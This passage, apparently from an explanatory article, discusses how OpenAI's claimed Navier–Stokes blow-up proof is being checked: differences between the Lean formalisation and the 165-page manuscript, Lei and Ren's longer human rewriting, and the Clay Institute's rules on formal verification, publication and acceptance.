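Bastounis and colleagues call these bounds hard to compare, but both are strong enough for the argument. A standard inequality shows that B is at most a constant times A + 1/R, so when A is large, neither bound grows faster than A^(3/2)/R. Friction inside the ball contributes A² with the opposite sign. For A = 100 and R = 1,000, ignoring constants, the pressure term is about 1 and the friction term is 10,000. The friction term therefore absorbs the pressure term, up to a remainder that vanishes as R → ∞.

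The two versions also prove these bounds differently. Riesz transforms express the pressure in terms of the velocity, and the manuscript cites a theorem about how they act on functions whose 3/2 power is integrable. The Lean proof needs only the simpler theorem for square-integrable functions, which follows directly from the Fourier transform. It also proves its bound at every time, not just at almost every time as in the manuscript.

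Neither difference reveals an error in the manuscript, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is correct. Their abstract says the Lean proof "does not correspond" to the written one, which is a sweeping description of two changed estimates in a 165-page manuscript, though they suspect there are more. They also expect to find differences in OpenAI's Euler proof, which they have examined only briefly.

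They recommend that mathematicians review the manuscript as carefully as any other. This is good advice because other researchers will use its lemmas, and the computer check may not cover those lemmas as the manuscript states them.

They also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. A text may define a number as the smallest one with some property, and no program can always determine whether such a number exists. Lean's function for the smallest element returns zero if there is none, so a translation can compile even when the number defined in the text does not exist. This result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare one manuscript with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

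### A rewriting by two mathematicians

Lei and Ren's account of the proof provides a different kind of check. They finished the first part in September and the second in November, and together the parts run to more than 280 pages, over 100 more than the original. To write out the argument at this length, they had to reconstruct its steps, and they would probably have noticed a serious gap. They mention no gap or error in OpenAI's argument in either introduction, and in the first part they call the work "a major advance".

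Some of Lei and Ren's changes also make the proof easier to check. They prove that the complete stress lies inside the cone by a fixed margin after all the corrections to the background, so that their first pulses can match it. They compute the pressure only once per cycle, which leaves fewer intermediate errors to track. Their second part starts from a list of six properties of the background, so a reader can check the waves without first working through the construction of the vortex.

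Lei and Ren first approximate the inner core by a linear model, which gives a shear strength greater than 3 at the core's outer edge. The proof then shows that the nonlinear core stays close enough to this model to keep the shear strength above 2, the threshold the pulses need.

Where Lei and Ren replace a step, however, their work supports their version of it, not OpenAI's. Their main theorem proves blow-up for the constructed flow on the whole of space, with viscosity one. It does not cover the periodic box or the uniqueness argument, where Bastounis and colleagues found the second difference.

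### What the Clay Institute requires

A computer check is not enough to win the prize. The rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. The institute alone decides whether a proof has gained that acceptance, and it does not take direct submissions. Because OpenAI released the proof in September 2026, the institute could not award the prize for it before September 2028.

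In its first statement, on 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the process as "deliberately unhurried" and said it hoped the work would bring "waves of new human understanding". By November, according to the Japanese science site Kagaku Naruhodo Shimbun, the institute listed Navier–Stokes as "Active", a separate category from "Unsolved".

The Clay Mathematics Institute published its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), on 4 December, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes, so work such as Lei and Ren's may matter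 more to the institute than another run of the Lean code.

The only Millennium Prize awarded so far followed a similar period of human checking. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, and separately John Morgan and Gang Tian, then wrote detailed accounts of it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize in 2010. Perelman declined the money. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.
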